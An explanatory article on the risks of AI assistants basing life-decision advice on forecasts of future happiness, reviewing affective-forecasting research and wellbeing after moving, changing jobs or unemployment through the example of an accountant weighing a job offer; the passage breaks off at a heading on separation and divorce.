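# Risks of AI life-decision advice built on predicted future happiness

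## What does it mean to base life advice on predicted happiness?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether to take a job, move to another city or leave a partner, and the answer often depends on a prediction of how each choice will feel. Psychologists use the term *affective forecasting* for predicting how one will feel after a future event. Since the 1990s they have found systematic errors in these predictions, though they still disagree about the size and causes of the errors. An assistant that tells someone what will make them happy also makes an affective forecast, but for another person and usually from a few sentences of description.

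Suppose an accountant likes her job well enough and lives ten minutes' walk from her closest friends. A firm in a city four hours away by train offers her a better-paid job. She describes all this to an AI assistant and asks whether she should go.

Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of the conversations in its sample were requests for advice on what to do in one's own life. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025.

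### From the question to the recommendation

An assistant that bases its advice on predicted happiness describes the options, forecasts how each will feel, ranks them and recommends one. It may do all of this in a single paragraph, and the accountant may notice only the recommendation.

A forecast of happiness depends on how fully the options are described. "Take the job" and "stay" each stand for a whole life, including a commute, a flat, colleagues and how the user spends Sundays. If two of the user's friends plan to leave the city next year, but the user doesn't mention it and the assistant doesn't ask, the forecast for staying will assume they are still there. Assistants have differed a great deal in how much they ask. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) put 100 questions about breakups, jobs, children, relocation and investments to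 five models of that time. DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61% of its replies, while OpenAI's GPT-4o asked none in 42%. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants, but an assistant can still either ask questions first or answer straight away.

The next step is to forecast how she will feel. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) conclude that people are good at predicting whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, but much less good at predicting its intensity and duration. The accountant can tell that more money will be pleasant and missing her friends will be unpleasant. Because one is pleasant and the other unpleasant, her decision depends on how strong each feeling will be and how long it will last, which are harder to predict.

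To rank the options, someone has to put pay and friendships on a common scale and compare totals. People usually do this in words rather than numbers. Anyone who says "the career benefits outweigh the social costs" is claiming to know the relative size of two feelings that the person deciding hasn't had yet.

Developers and researchers have taken opposite approaches to the last step. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that ChatGPT should not answer a question such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, but should ask questions and help the person weigh pros and cons. An experimental prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tells the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences, even when the trade-offs are close. The two examples show how much room a designer has, although the prompt was written for research and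 is not evidence of how any company sets up its product.

An assistant that only lists pros and cons, without recommending a choice, still relies on a forecast of happiness. If it lists "higher salary" as a pro and "distance from friends" as a con, it has chosen which sources of happiness and unhappiness to include, and the accountant has to predict how strongly each will affect her. Any errors in her predictions will then affect her decision.

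### How a forecast gets into the conversation

Sometimes the prediction comes from the user. The accountant might write, "I'd be so much happier on that salary, should I go?" In one of Cahyono and Subramanian's test questions, the user writes, "I believe having a child would bring me immense joy," and asks for advice on whether to start trying. The salary and the distance are facts about the accountant's situation, but her happiness is a prediction, though she states it in the same sentence and the same tone. An assistant that treats all of this as given adopts her forecast without examining it.

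The assistant can also state a forecast of its own, such as "You will probably be lonely for a few months and then settle in." This kind of forecast is the easiest to examine because it gives a direction and a rough duration, and the user could say a year later whether it came true.

Advice often implies a forecast without stating one, even when it sounds like a judgement about someone's priorities. "You would regret staying" predicts that she will feel regret if she stays, and that the regret will be strong enough to weigh against everything staying would give her. It doesn't specify how strong the regret will be or when she will feel it, so she has little to check it against. People's own forecasts of regret aren't reliably right either. In the two studies of *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overpredicted their regret after failing in a negotiation, but slightly underpredicted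 it after receiving better marks than they had expected. Lowering every prediction of regret by a fixed amount would therefore also be a mistake.

### What "happier" refers to

*Subjective wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going by their own report. Researchers mainly measure two kinds. *Life satisfaction* is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. *Experienced wellbeing* is how a person feels from moment to moment, measured close to the time. The OECD (2025), which advises national statistics offices on these surveys, calls the two kinds "life evaluation" and "affect". It adds a third component, eudaimonia, which covers the sense that one's life is worthwhile and has meaning.

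The accountant's two options could rank differently on the two main measures. In the new city, she might rate her life higher overall because her career is going well, but spend more of her evenings feeling lonely. "You'll be happier there" would then be true on one measure and false on the other. Until the assistant specifies which measure it means, its prediction is too vague to be right or wrong.

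Three more terms describe how or why such predictions go wrong. The *impact bias* is overestimating how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. *Focalism* is thinking about one event and neglecting everything else that will be going on at the time. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, proposed it as one source of the impact bias. When the accountant imagines the new job, she pictures the first payslip but not the broken boiler or the month-long cold that will fill her attention in either city. *Adaptation* is the return of wellbeing, partly or fully, towards its earlier level after a change, as when she gets used to the new salary. Unlike the other two, adaptation is a change in wellbeing itself, and the error is failing to expect it.

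### Where an assistant's forecast comes from

An AI assistant is built on a *language model*, a system with billions of adjustable numbers that a developer first trains to predict text. The model receives part of a passage, such as a book or forum post, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a post by someone who has just moved for work. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, collects ratings of the model's answers from people or other models, and adjusts it to produce the better-rated kinds more often. For instance, to improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two responses to each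 of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of the model graded them against the company's written principles. Either stage of training could shape a happiness forecast. Marks and Vollberg (2026) point out in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that models learn from text full of people's reports of how outcomes felt, and that post-trained models readily put a number on how good or bad a gain or loss would feel. But what people write about a move doesn't measure how they feel two years later. And because the scenarios in a procedure like Anthropic's are invented, the grades can't depend on real outcomes.

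### Errors of size and errors of ranking

The error in a forecast is a subtraction:

forecast error = predicted wellbeing − experienced wellbeing

"Experienced" here means the person's actual later wellbeing, on whichever measure was predicted. A positive error means that the person or the assistant predicted a better life than the one that followed.

Comparing predicted feelings with reported ones only makes sense if both refer to the same thing, and in research they often haven't. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes feelings *about* an event from feelings *in general*. It argues that people in forecasting studies often predict how they will feel about the event, because the researcher has just asked them to imagine it, but later report how they feel in general, because the follow-up question doesn't mention it. If so, some of the apparent error comes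 from asking two different questions. An adviser can easily make the same mistake. "You'll love the salary" may be accurate about the moments when the accountant thinks about her salary, but tell her very little about how she will feel on an ordinary day.

Suppose the assistant avoids that problem and predicts her life satisfaction two years from now on a scale from 0 to 10. In this invented example, the job would add 0.2 points and losing her friends would take away 0.5, so moving would leave her 0.3 points worse off than staying. The assistant predicts the loss correctly but overestimates the gain from the job as 0.8 points. It therefore predicts that moving would leave her 0.3 points better off, and recommends the move. If it had exaggerated both effects fourfold, it would have predicted a net loss of 1.2 points and recommended staying.

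| | Job | Friends | Net effect of moving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would really happen | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Stay |
| Forecast with only the job inflated fourfold | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | Move |
| Forecast with both inflated fourfold | +0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | Stay |

When the forecast inflates both effects, it misses the true net effect by 0.9 points but still gives the right advice. When it inflates only the effect of the job, it misses by 0.6 points, a smaller error of *size*, but makes an error of *ranking* by putting the worse option first. Much of the research on impact bias reports an average error, which is not enough on its own to work out how many decisions would be wrong.

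Let G be the true gain from moving and L the true loss, so the true net effect is G − L. If the forecast multiplies the gain by *a* and the loss by *b*, it predicts a net effect of *a*G − *b*L. When *a* and *b* are the same positive number, the forecast has the same sign as the true net effect. If staying is really better, the forecast wrongly favours moving once *a*/*b* exceeds L/G. For the accountant, L/G is 2.5. Doubling only the gain still leaves staying ahead (0.4 − 0.5 is negative), but tripling it reverses the ranking. If her friends had been worth 1.0 point to her, even the fourfold exaggeration would not have changed the ranking. Bias therefore damages a choice mainly when it distorts some parts of the choice more than others and the options are close enough for the difference to matter.

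There are reasons to expect forecasts to be more wrong about some parts of a choice than others. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) describes an "isolation effect" in which people comparing options give too much weight to features that differ visibly and too little to features that differ less but matter more. Students, for example, expected their dormitory buildings to affect their happiness more than the social life inside. The accountant's offer letter includes a salary but no figure for the value of having friends ten minutes away. Errors could also be uneven because people adapt to some changes more than others. If the raise is worth 0.8 points in the first month and fades to 0.2, while she keeps missing her friends as much as she did at first, a forecast that takes the first month as typical would be right about the friends and four times too high about the job.

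An inflated forecast can mislead even when it ranks the options correctly. Suppose moving in the example would really make her happier, but by 0.1 points rather than the forecast 0.4. If she must sell her flat at a loss to move, she might accept that loss for 0.4 points but refuse it for 0.1. The forecast inflates the happiness gain but not the financial loss, so she compares them unevenly.

Unbiased forecasts can also rank options wrongly. In the original case, moving lowers her score by 0.3 points. If an assistant's forecasts of that difference are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will still favour moving about 27% of the time.

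The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data of 11 articles on affective forecasting and found that the forecasts were more accurate in relative than in absolute terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*. People who expected to feel worst about an event tended to feel worst, even when nearly everyone had overestimated how strongly they would react. This is encouraging, but it compares different people facing the same event, whereas the accountant has to rank two possible futures of her own and will live through only one of them.

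## How accurately do people predict their own feelings, and why do they err?

Psychologists have found the impact bias in predictions about events as different as tenure decisions, student housing and romantic breakups. Critics later traced part of it to how the researchers asked their questions. The remaining bias matters to anyone deciding whether to move or to leave a partner, because it affects their predictions of how they will feel on ordinary days.

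### Tenure, housing and breakups

Assistant professors at American universities who are denied tenure, a permanent post, normally have to leave. In one of the six studies in *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. They also surveyed people who had already received their decision. The assistant professors expected tenure to make a large difference to their happiness for the first five years. Among people who had received their decision less than five years earlier, those who got tenure were not reliably happier than those who were denied it.

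This comparison uses one group's forecasts and a different group's reported feelings. If the people who answered the survey after a refusal were mainly those who had ended up in good situations, the comparison makes recovery look easier than it was.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) avoided the problem in *Location, Location, Location* by following the same students over time. Their university used a lottery to assign first-year students to twelve houses, some badly wanted and others dreaded. Students predicted before the draw how happy they would be in a good or bad house, then reported how happy they were after living there for a while. They had expected the house to matter a great deal, but residents of the desirable and undesirable houses were about equally happy. Differences in temperament can't easily explain this, because the lottery decided who lived where. A student who gave up something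 valuable for a better house would have gained very little happiness. However, the students stayed on one campus among the same classmates, while the accountant with the job offer would be moving away from the people she knows.

Forecasts about breakups are harder to test because researchers can't schedule a breakup. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting Distress Following Romantic Breakup*, followed first-year students for nine months. For 26 students who broke up, they had a forecast from about two weeks before the breakup and reports from the three months after it. These students had overestimated their distress, mostly in the first weeks, but predicted fairly well how fast it would fade. The error was largest among students who were most in love, who thought they were unlikely to find a new partner soon, or whose partner had ended the relationship. The sample is small,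 and the findings may not apply to the end of a marriage with children and a mortgage.

### Focalism and the focusing illusion

Wilson and colleagues, who proposed focalism in 2000, tested it on college football fans. The fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after their team won or lost. Some of them first estimated how long they would spend on ordinary activities, such as classes, studying and seeing friends, on a future day. These fans made milder predictions and were less prone to overestimate how long the result would affect them. The best explanation from two further studies was that picturing the rest of their week made people realise it would distract them from the game.

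A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that thinking about her absent friends lowers the accountant's mood by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that the move has no other effect on her mood:

effect on average mood = share of time spent thinking about it × effect while thinking about it

A woman who moves away from her friends might feel 20 points worse while she is thinking about them. If she thinks about them for a tenth of her waking hours, her average mood falls by 2 points. If she expects to think about them half the time, she predicts a fall of 10. She correctly predicts how sad the thoughts will make her, but overestimates the effect of the move fivefold because she overestimates how often she will have them. This calculation assumes that the move affects her mood only when she thinks about her friends. That assumption suits a football result better than a friendship,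 since an evening alone can be duller than an evening with friends even when she isn't thinking about what she is missing.

The *focusing illusion* is the tendency to overrate how much a factor matters to overall happiness because one is paying attention to it. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) gave the standard demonstration in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*. Among about 2,000 students at universities in the Midwest and Southern California, some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, and others guessed how a student like themselves would answer in one of the two regions. The students' own ratings were the same in both places. The guessers in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, and their beliefs about climate and cultural opportunities accounted for the expected difference. They were right that California had the advantage in weather, but weather mattered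 much less to students' overall satisfaction than it seemed to when people compared the two regions.

The two errors overlap, and psychologists sometimes use the names loosely. Focalism is imagining an event and leaving out the other things that will fill the days after it. The focusing illusion is judging a whole life by whichever feature a person is thinking about. It can occur even when nobody is predicting the future, since the students in Schkade and Kahneman's study were guessing about people living in California at that moment. The accountant could avoid focalism by picturing an ordinary Tuesday in the new city in full, with its commute and laundry, and still fall for the focusing illusion by considering only the salary when she decides which life would be better overall.

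Equal averages in two regions don't show how moving between them affects a person. Californians may have got used to the sunshine or compare their lives with other Californians', and people who choose to move aren't a random sample of students. Surveys that follow the same people before and after a move are better suited to measuring its effect.

### Immune neglect

Another explanation, which gives the 1998 paper on tenure its title, is *immune neglect*, people's failure to foresee how far they will reinterpret and recover from a bad event. Gilbert and his colleagues compared the mind's ways of softening bad news to an immune system. People readily decide that a job they lost was wrong for them anyway, or that a partner who left was never really kind.

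The tenure result fits this idea but doesn't test it, because the professors could have recovered for many reasons. A mock job interview in the same paper comes closer to testing it. Students applied for an attractive job and learned that they hadn't got it. In one version a single interviewer made the decision, and in the other a panel did. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss than a panel's, but the students didn't take this into account and expected to feel about equally bad in either case. Ten minutes after the news, those rejected by a single interviewer felt better than those rejected by a panel. This difference is hard to explain by focalism, because both groups were thinking about the same kind of rejection for the same length of time.

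Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found something similar with good outcomes in *Decisions and Revisions*. Photography students chose one of their own prints to keep. Some could change their minds over the following days, and those who couldn't ended up liking their print more. People didn't predict this and tended to prefer having the option to swap. The study shows that people can misjudge how they will feel about a choice because they misjudge how they will come to think about it. But choosing a print is a minor decision, and the result doesn't imply that people would be happier with a move if they made it irreversible.

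Immune neglect makes people expect bad outcomes to feel worse than they will, so someone weighing a risky move against a safe job will tend to give too much weight to possible failure. But recovery is not guaranteed. How completely people adapt depends on what has happened to them, and the experiments above lasted only minutes or days.

### Projecting present feelings onto the future

A hungry shopper buys too much food. Economists call this kind of mistake *projection bias*: people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) gave it a simple form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. Let *u*(future) be how much a person will really value something in the state they will be in, and *u*(now) how much they would value it in the state they are in today. The prediction is a mixture of the two:

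predicted value = (1 − α) × *u*(future) + α × *u*(now)

If α is 0, the person predicts perfectly. If α is 1, they assume they will always feel as they do now. If α is in between, they know their feelings will change but underestimate by how much.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered office workers in Amsterdam a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it after lunch, when they would probably be full, 42% of the workers who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, compared with 26% of those who chose while full. Workers' hunger when they chose affected what they ordered, even though it had nothing to do with how they would feel a week later.

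Suppose the accountant has just had a row with her manager. On a scale from 0 to 10, staying would be worth 6.5 to her in her usual frame of mind, but 4.5 as she feels tonight. With an α of 0.5, she predicts 5.5 for staying. If moving would be worth 6.0, and the row doesn't affect how she sees the new job, then tonight she will prefer to move, but once she has calmed down she will prefer to stay. An assistant she consults tonight gets only her current view of the choice.

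Projection can push a forecast either way, whereas immune neglect mainly makes people overestimate how bad they will feel. Someone who is calm may underestimate how strongly they will react later. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) collects several cases of underestimation. For example, people underestimate how strongly they will respond to the smell of baking cookies when they can't smell it at the time of prediction. People also underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger, which could matter to someone wondering how lonely a new city will be.

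### Is the impact bias a product of the questions?

The first studies led psychologists to conclude that people overestimate the emotional effect of almost everything. In 2012, Levine and colleagues set out to show that much of this apparent overestimation was an artefact of the mismatch described earlier, between feelings about an event and feelings in general.

They found that most people who had just imagined an event misread the question about their general feelings in this way. Someone who misreads it will almost certainly overestimate their feelings, even with perfect self-knowledge.

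Levine's team had people predict, and later report, their feelings about the result of an election or exam and their feelings in general. People accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result, but overestimated when asked about their feelings in general. When the researchers made clear that they meant overall mood, the overestimation shrank but did not disappear. The team also reanalysed earlier research and found reliable overestimation only in studies that had asked the general question some time after the event.

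That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because focalism and immune neglect both predict it. A delay allows time for other events to affect how people feel and for people to come to terms with a loss. The experiments on wording are more convincing because they change the question while keeping the event the same.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013). They objected to how Levine's team had chosen and interpreted the earlier studies, and argued that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without the mismatch. Levine's team responded that year in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They stood by their result on intensity but agreed that people overestimate other aspects of their future feelings.

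In a 2019 paper, Lench and colleagues turned that compromise into a testable theory. They distinguished how intensely people feel about an event, how often they feel that emotion, and how the event affects their mood. They expected people to predict intensity well, because someone thinking about an exam grade has the same thing in mind before and after getting it. They expected people to predict frequency less well, because nobody can foresee what else will be on their mind, and mood less well, because people gradually cope. They posted their general approach and hypotheses before collecting the data.

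The predictions held for 643 students waiting for a midterm grade and for 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Both groups forecast intensity more accurately than frequency or mood, and their overestimates of the effect on mood grew over time. In three experiments that tested the causes, changing how important an event seemed produced errors in forecasts of intensity, while changing how often people thought about it produced errors in forecasts of frequency. Similarly, the accountant can be right about the 20 points and still misjudge the share of her day.

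The critics were right that the strong version of the impact bias, in which people don't know how they will react, is wrong, and that the early studies exaggerated the average error. But a smaller bias remains. People overestimate how often they will think about an event and how much it will affect their general mood, and the second error grows with time. Eastwick's study complicates this picture because students misjudged how they would feel in the first weeks after a breakup more than how quickly they would recover, but it included only 26 students.

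The surviving part of the error matters more for life decisions, because the accountant will spend most of her time in the new city not thinking about having moved. Calling the rest a misunderstanding doesn't help her much, since she may misunderstand the question in the same way when she asks herself. Researchers can fix a study by rewording the question, but that can't undo a job choice someone has already made based on the wrong answer. People may reason more carefully when a real job is at stake than when they fill in a questionnaire, and the experiments on wording don't settle whether they do.

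### How well people forecast ordinary days

Most of this research concerns unusual events, but *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary ones. Its 209 participants in Australia first predicted how they would feel over the coming week. During that week, an app asked them nine times a day how they felt at that moment, on scales from 0 to 100. Every evening they rated the day as a whole and predicted how they would feel the next day.

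An average error doesn't show whether people can predict which days will be better. Someone who predicts happiness scores of 30, 40 and 50 for three days, then reports 50, 40 and 30, has an average error of zero because the overestimate and underestimate cancel out, even though the predicted order is backwards.

The average errors were as follows, with a plus sign where people predicted more of a feeling than they later reported.

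| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Positive feelings next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Negative feelings next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

Moeck and colleagues describe the errors as small, which is fair for predictions about the next day but hardly for predictions of negative feelings over a week. People predicted a level of about 40 and reported about 24 from moment to moment, so they expected roughly two-thirds more negative feeling than they reported. The standardised gap is 0.89, which psychologists usually count as large. Some of the gap may come from the method, because people made the weekly forecast in the first survey. Shrout and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective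 Reports*, found that people report more negative feelings the first time they answer such questions than they do later.

The table also shows that the size of the error depends on whether forecasts are compared with people's memories or with their feelings at the time. The average forecast of negative feelings for the next day was 29.5. Looking back that evening, people also rated the day 29.5 on average, but their ratings during the day averaged only 23.7. Moeck and colleagues suggest that predictions and recollections both draw on memory, whereas ratings in the moment draw on the feeling itself. Earlier research on holidays also found that people predicted and remembered stronger emotions than they reported while they were away. A forecast will therefore tend to seem more accurate when it is checked by asking "how was your year?" than when it is checked against ratings taken every few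 hours.

Mathieu and Gosling found that forecasts are more accurate in relative than in absolute terms, but their finding compared different people facing one event. Moeck and colleagues also compared each person with themselves. People who forecast more negative feeling than others did experience more of it. For every 10 points of difference between two people's usual forecasts, their feelings in the moment differed by about 8. The link was much weaker within one person. When somebody expected tomorrow to be 10 points worse than their own usual day, it was on average about 2.5 points worse.

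The forecasts were informative, but people knew much more about how they generally feel than about which of their days would be good. The spread of the evening ratings implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between forecast and experience across one person's days, or slightly less for negative feelings, so forecasts account for a tenth or less of the day-to-day variation. The accountant is choosing between two futures of her own, so she needs to predict differences within her own life, which is harder. But a single day is noisy, and two cities could produce larger and steadier differences in how she feels than a Wednesday and a Thursday. The study can't show whether people would rank two cities more accurately than two days.

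People predicted somewhat more accurately when they had a specific event in mind. In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni were asked each morning for two weeks to name the event they were least looking forward to that day and predict how it would make them feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. When someone expected an event to feel a full point worse than their usual dreaded event, it felt about half a point worse. People overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as negative feeling overall, but showed no reliable error for sadness or disgust. The group was small, and the evening question asked them to look back over their day, so their answers may reflect more than the event.

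These errors are consistent with a theory by Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017), which Moeck and colleagues used to derive their predictions. According to the theory, people are most likely to overestimate their reaction to an event when they expect it to have a large impact, think it is probable and feel that it is close. A job offer with a Friday deadline meets all three conditions, so the theory gives more reason to expect an exaggerated forecast in that case than when the same move is a vague idea for some time in the next ten years.

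For personal events further ahead, people can even make the opposite error and expect to feel worse than they do. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, recruited people at a university hospital and asked each to pick a near-certain event four weeks away. The events included buying a home, a grandson's birthday and having to give the family bad medical news. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), the 295 people who completed the study expected, on average, to feel 6.99 shortly after the event and reported 7.49 within eight hours of it. Those with higher forecasts also tended to report better feelings afterwards.

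Christophe and Hansenne describe this as underestimating the intensity of both good and bad events, especially bad ones. But on their scale, a person who scores a bad event higher than expected has found it less bad, which is the ordinary impact bias. Only the good events went against that bias, because they turned out better than people had predicted. The researchers excluded events with uncertain outcomes, so the result applies more to a move that is already settled than to one that might fall through.

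### Elections, and why people don't learn from their forecasts

Psychologists use elections to study these predictions because everyone gets the result at the same time and about half the voters are disappointed. People do not always err in the same direction. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, supporters of the losing candidates in 2004 and 2008 overestimated their distress, while the winners' supporters were accurate or underestimated their pleasure. In *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, Dolan (2024) describes research in which people generally expected stronger emotions than they felt. Trump supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden were the exception and felt more than they had predicted.

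Elections can also have a real effect on how people feel. Stavrova (2026) and three colleagues surveyed 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the 2024 presidential election to sixteen weeks after it. As the results came in, Democratic supporters' wellbeing, optimism and sense of control over their lives fell. They also trusted institutions less and became more cynical about other people. Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction. Some of these changes were still there four months later, when the survey ended. A Democrat who had predicted feeling worse through the winter would have been right about the direction of the change and at least partly right about how long it lasted.

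Earlier forecasting studies mostly ignored whether people can foresee changes in their outlook, such as in trust and cynicism, as well as in their mood. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) assessed how accurately people predicted both their emotional reactions and changes in more lasting traits. The question applies to private decisions too. Someone who moves for work may become more confident, or more suspicious of strangers, and will then judge the move with that new outlook.

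To correct their forecasts, people have to remember what they predicted, and those memories can be wrong. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, had 243 Americans imagine the 2024 election beforehand and recall their predictions afterwards. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, and being more optimistic than they had been. Trump voters made the opposite errors. In each case, the altered memory made better sense of how the person felt after the election.

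Boeltzig and colleagues studied predictions about a public event, and people may remember more accurately what they expected from a marriage or a job. If they don't, they will learn less from experience than they should. The accountant may remember that her last move was hard and that she knew it would be, but unless she wrote down her expectations at the time, she has little way to check whether she did know.

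## What happens to wellbeing after people move, change jobs or separate?

To check a forecast such as "you'll be over the divorce in a year", an adviser needs to know how people's lives go after a divorce. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reports that most people's wellbeing is stable, but that some events alter it for a long time. It describes how surveys that followed the same people for years changed psychologists' views in the 2000s. For decades before that, many had believed in a "hedonic treadmill", a term from 1971 for the idea that people get used to whatever happens and return to their old level of happiness.

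Many of these findings come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of people across Germany that began in 1984. Respondents rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 each year, so researchers can compare the same person's answers before and after a wedding or a job loss.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose a survey finds that people who moved for work are happier than people who turned down a move. The movers may have had better offers or fewer friends to leave behind. If so, the accountant can't expect the same result from moving. Researchers call this problem *selection*, meaning that people who choose a change differ from those who don't.

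Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of differences between them that never change, such as a cheerful temperament, but not the effect of anything that changes at the same time as the event. If a man resigns because his depression has lifted, resigning will appear to have cured him.

Wellbeing also often shifts before the event. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared the life satisfaction of Germans who divorced with its level more than four years before the divorce. It was 0.51 points lower in the last year before the divorce and 0.27 points lower in the first year after. A researcher who began measuring a year before the divorce would therefore report a gain of about a quarter of a point, while one who began more than four years before would report a loss of about the same size. Part of the explanation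 is that German law normally requires couples to live apart for at least a year before they divorce, so much of the distress of separating comes before the divorce.

Neither figure shows whether an unhappily married person would be happier if they left. Answering that requires knowing how they would feel if they stayed, and a marriage that has been getting worse for three years might not return to what it was. A panel survey can only record the life someone actually lived. Experiments that use a lottery to decide who makes a change come closer to providing the comparison, because the losers' wellbeing indicates how the winners would have felt without the change.

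Events also come in clusters. Couples often move in together, marry and have a child within a few years. If a statistical model includes only the wedding, its estimate of the wedding's effect may include the effects of the baby. For this reason, newer research with the German panel, which PsyPost reported on in 2024, put many life events into the same model. The accountant's move would likewise bring a new job, a new flat and new neighbours at once.

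### Moving

In an experiment called Moving to Opportunity, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used a lottery to decide which families got help to move house. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 low-income families who lived in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some families won a voucher towards the rent of a private home anywhere, others won one that they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%, and a control group got no voucher.

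Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, reported on interviews with 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years later. Those who had won a voucher were about 0.1 standard deviations happier on a question with three possible answers, "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". That average includes many families who never used their voucher, since only 48% of those with a restricted voucher and 63% of those with an ordinary one moved with it. If the offer affected only the families who used it, their gain was between 0.16 and 0.20 standard deviations.

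The researchers also estimated that living in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised happiness by as much as the gap in happiness between families whose annual incomes differ by $13,000. Families in the control group had an average income of only about $20,000.

However, the vouchers had no detectable effect on whether the adults could support themselves. Anyone judging the move by its effect on earnings would have called it a failure, but only about 6% of the families gave getting a job as one of their two main reasons for wanting to move. About three-quarters gave getting away from gangs and drugs.

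Families in the control group also moved, about twice on average during the study and often to less poor areas, so the experiment did not compare moving with staying put. The vouchers helped the other families move to less poor areas sooner. A year after the lottery, their neighbourhoods had an average poverty rate of 34%, compared with 50% for the control group. By the time of the interviews the gap had shrunk to about 3 percentage points, but the voucher families were still happier.

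So a move can make people happier for a decade or more when it takes them away from danger and poverty. The accountant would be leaving a place she likes, and she can't learn from the experiment how much happiness people lose by living far from close friends.

In the months before reunification, East Germans were far too optimistic about how satisfied they would be five years later, according to a 2009 study by Frijters and colleagues that Odermatt and Stutzer describe. Those who moved to West Germany overestimated their future satisfaction by more than those who stayed. This is a reason for caution about a forecast from someone who is already keen to move. It doesn't mean that moving made people less happy, since the movers may simply have hoped for more.

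### Changing or losing a job

People who change jobs tend to be happier at first, but the gain later fades. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* (2019) cites research by Chadi and Hetschko on job changes as an example of a general pattern, in which happiness shifts after an event and usually returns to its old level within a few months or a year. The paper mentions this only in passing, and it gives the same timetable for divorce, which is faster than the German data described below suggest. The fading is plausible, but the timetable is a weak basis for telling the accountant when her excitement will wear off.

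Some of the early improvement may also be relief. If someone's last year in the old job was unusually bad, a return to their normal wellbeing will look like a benefit of the new job.

For unemployment, however, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) found little evidence that men adapt. Their paper, *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used twenty years of data from the German panel. They could not rule out complete recovery from a layoff, but this is compatible with the first finding because someone who is laid off can soon start another job. The harm seems to come more from being out of work than from the dismissal itself.

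Odermatt and Stutzer counted everyone who became unemployed, including those who later found work. In the first year, this group's satisfaction was 0.82 points below its earlier level, and five years later it was still 0.16 points below. Clark and his colleagues, who dropped people from the analysis once they found a job, had found no recovery. Odermatt and Stutzer also found none among the few who stayed unemployed for five years, so people recover from unemployment largely by finding work.

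To check whether low satisfaction was a cause of unemployment rather than a result, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at 358 people who lost their jobs because their workplace had closed, which has little to do with anyone's mood. Their satisfaction fell even more, by 1.08 points in the first year. Five years later it was 0.14 points below its earlier level, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

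Having been unemployed before doesn't seem to make it easier to go through again. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that life satisfaction generally falls further with repeated unemployment.

The accountant might get used to a dull job in the new city, but people find unemployment the hardest outcome to adapt to. If the new firm is less secure than her present one, a forecast that compares only salaries and colleagues leaves out the greater risk that she will lose her job.

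### Separation and divorce

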